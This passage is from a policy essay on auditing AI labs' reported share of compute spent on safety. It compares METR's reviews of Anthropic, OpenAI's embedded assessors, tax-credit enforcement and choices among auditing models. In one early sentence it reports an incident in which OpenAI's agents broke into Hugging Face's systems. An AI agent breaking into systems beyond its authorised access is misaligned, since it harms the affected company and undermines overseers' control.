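No outside assessor is known to have verified a lab's safety share, but several have examined other claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of a risk report. METR also ran a longer study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the embedded assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

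| Engagement | What the assessors got | What the lab controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | It could veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of access, internal data and about 15 interviews | It could decline requests and redact non-public information |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach | Six days at OpenAI's offices for three researchers | It agreed to seven questions and could redact non-public information |
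| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within an agreed scope | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic used neither its veto nor its power to redact on the risk report review. Its terms have since become better for assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, whose reports the company can redact narrowly but not veto. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space.

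The study of research speed came closest to testing a safety share. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic and METR planned to check how the company divided its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a shortage of staff time. But a company under a tax examination can't cancel the part that deals with its research credit, and a certifier of safety shares would need the same protection.

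METR says it saw figures for training compute in each domain of training (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These figures could help an auditor check a total, but they don't show which work was for safety.

Anthropic's redactions to the study included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts his view that the withheld information had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own research. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

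Redaction would probably do less harm to a certificate for a safety share, because percentages reveal little about a lab's methods and readers of a financial audit never see the auditor's evidence either. The lack of oversight of the certifier is a worse problem. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies and can fine or bar a firm for poor work. No such body can inspect METR's files to check whether the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

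Access to private documents has already proved useful, even without publication of the evidence. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which saw both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A certifier who saw a lab's internal estimates of its safety share could also check whether the lab had published the most flattering one.

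### How much access is enough?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust from the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, involves more non-public information and a broader view of the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Some of the many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes how far current methods fall short.

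These levels don't match the accountants' levels. An annual audit can give reasonable assurance without ruling out a well-organised fraud, so an auditor might give reasonable assurance on a safety share at level 2, provided the criteria were good enough. Brundage and his colleagues list compute allocation among the information that auditors should be able to see, along with staff interviews and governance records, so a safety share would fit into the audits they propose. They would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, so an auditor could publish a second safety share under a stricter definition.

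To test how access affects an audit, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how far each could see into the model under audit, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. More data and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a response to a different question.

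The comparison with compute records is loose, because Goyal and colleagues were studying access to models. Still, a similar pattern seems likely. If the ledger contains only honest mistakes, the auditor mainly needs a big enough sample. If someone has doctored it, sampling more entries won't help, and the auditor needs the code and outputs behind them.

### What makes a tax claim answerable

An R&D claim has legal consequences that a lab's voluntarily published safety share does not. The table compares the two, using the American rules for R&D claims.

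| | Research credit | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand records | The IRS can issue a summons and ask a court to enforce it | Assessors see what the lab agrees to show them |
| Penalties | Usually 20% of the underpaid tax, or 75% for fraud | None specific to the figure |
| Signature | An officer signs the tax return under penalty of perjury | Nobody has to sign |
| Liability for a false claim | Wilfully signing a false return is a crime | Only general law, such as the rules against misleading investors |
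| Appeal | The company can go to court | No tribunal exists for either side |

General law could matter more once a lab has public shareholders. A false safety share might then count as securities fraud, but investors would have to show, among other things, that the figure mattered to them and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Showing that it mattered would be hard for a figure about 6% of research compute. If the lab put the figure in its financial filings, as Dean and Larsen would like, its chief executive and finance chief would have to certify those filings personally. Reporting under a state transparency law such as California's SB 53 would be an easier first step.

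The financial penalties in tax law are a weak deterrent. If the IRS discovers that a company deliberately overclaimed $1 million, the company must repay it plus a penalty of $200,000 at the usual 20% rate. Ignoring interest, overclaiming is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 83% (1 ÷ 1.2). Even with the 75% penalty for fraud, the chance would have to be at least 57%. HMRC checked only 17% of British claims in 2023–24. Other things must also keep most companies honest, including the personal risk to whoever signs, the cost of an enquiry, and ordinary scruples.

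This suggests that the cheapest way to improve a reported safety share would be to have a named executive sign a statement that the lab applied its published definition to all its compute and told the auditor about every known exception. The signature would cost almost nothing and would give staff a reason to tell the executive about doubtful labels.

Since no tax is at stake, a fine would need another base, such as the cost of the mislabelled compute. In the earlier illustration using Anthropic's accounts, half of the safety compute for six months was actually capability research, at a cost of about $195 million. A 20% fine would be $39 million, which a lab in a race might gladly pay. A regulator enforcing a minimum share could instead make the lab provide the missing GPU-hours in the next period, plus a surcharge. Similarly, a company in the European carbon market that fails to hand over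 enough emission allowances pays a fine and still owes the allowances.

The right of appeal protects the lab, because an assessor might wrongly reject unusual safety experiments. At present, a lab can only argue in public or withhold its cooperation. Brundage and his colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication. That is sensible, but if a certificate had legal consequences, a lab would also need someone independent to settle disputes about what the definition means.

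### Who pays, and who understands the work?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and used them mostly to analyse data. According to METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Its main funding comes from elsewhere, and METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR is therefore more financially independent of the lab than an accounting firm is of the client that pays its fee.

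METR is less independent in other respects. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also recognises that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges thinks that METR's people would probably fail the independence test for accountants, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

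The point about authority is the strongest. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, though the arrangement is still voluntary. The suggestion that METR can't be critical looks weaker. In May, METR (2026) argued that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence. Anthropic gave METR much wider access a few months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risks were low but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

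The certifier would also need skills in both auditing and AI research. Accounting firms know how to draw samples, reconcile totals and resist a client's pressure, but few of their staff could tell whether an interpretability experiment addresses a safety question. An organisation like METR has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. ISAE 3000 lets an accountant rely on an outside expert while keeping responsibility for the conclusion, so an accounting firm could sign the certificate and hire AI researchers to judge the sampled jobs. The researchers shouldn't come from a competing lab, and recent employees of the lab being certified would be little better.

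### A private auditor, a licensed verifier or a public examiner

A private auditor under contract could start now, without any new law. But the lab would choose the auditor, so it could look for one with a lenient view of dual-purpose work and end the contract after a bad result.

Licensing would reduce that risk. A lab would still choose and perhaps pay its verifier, but only from a list, and the licensing body could strike off a verifier who approved bad figures. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that need government approval. They also want standard contract terms, so that labs can't shop around, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. But with only a handful of leading labs, there may be work for just three or four verifiers, and a licensing body would hesitate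 to strike one off.

A public examiner could demand records and sample every lab, including those that would never volunteer a figure. HMRC learned how much R&D relief was wrongly claimed only because it could pick claims at random and companies couldn't opt out. The United States could do some of this without creating an agency. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows about the speed of its research, and a committee could demand compute records in the same way, though that would be a single inquiry, not a regular audit. The main argument against a public examiner is that it may lack expertise. The IRS has lost more than a quarter of its staff and sends junior engineers to judge research claims, and AI researchers are harder to recruit than engineers. Labs would also worry about leaks of their most valuable information.

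Lifland, who also advocates VCAD, would use third-party auditors, ideally with government support. That seems right for a binding minimum, where an auditor without legal powers would face a lab with a strong reason to hide things. For a voluntary figure such as Anthropic's 6%, agreed procedures by a private firm, with the results published in full, would already give readers far more information than they have now.
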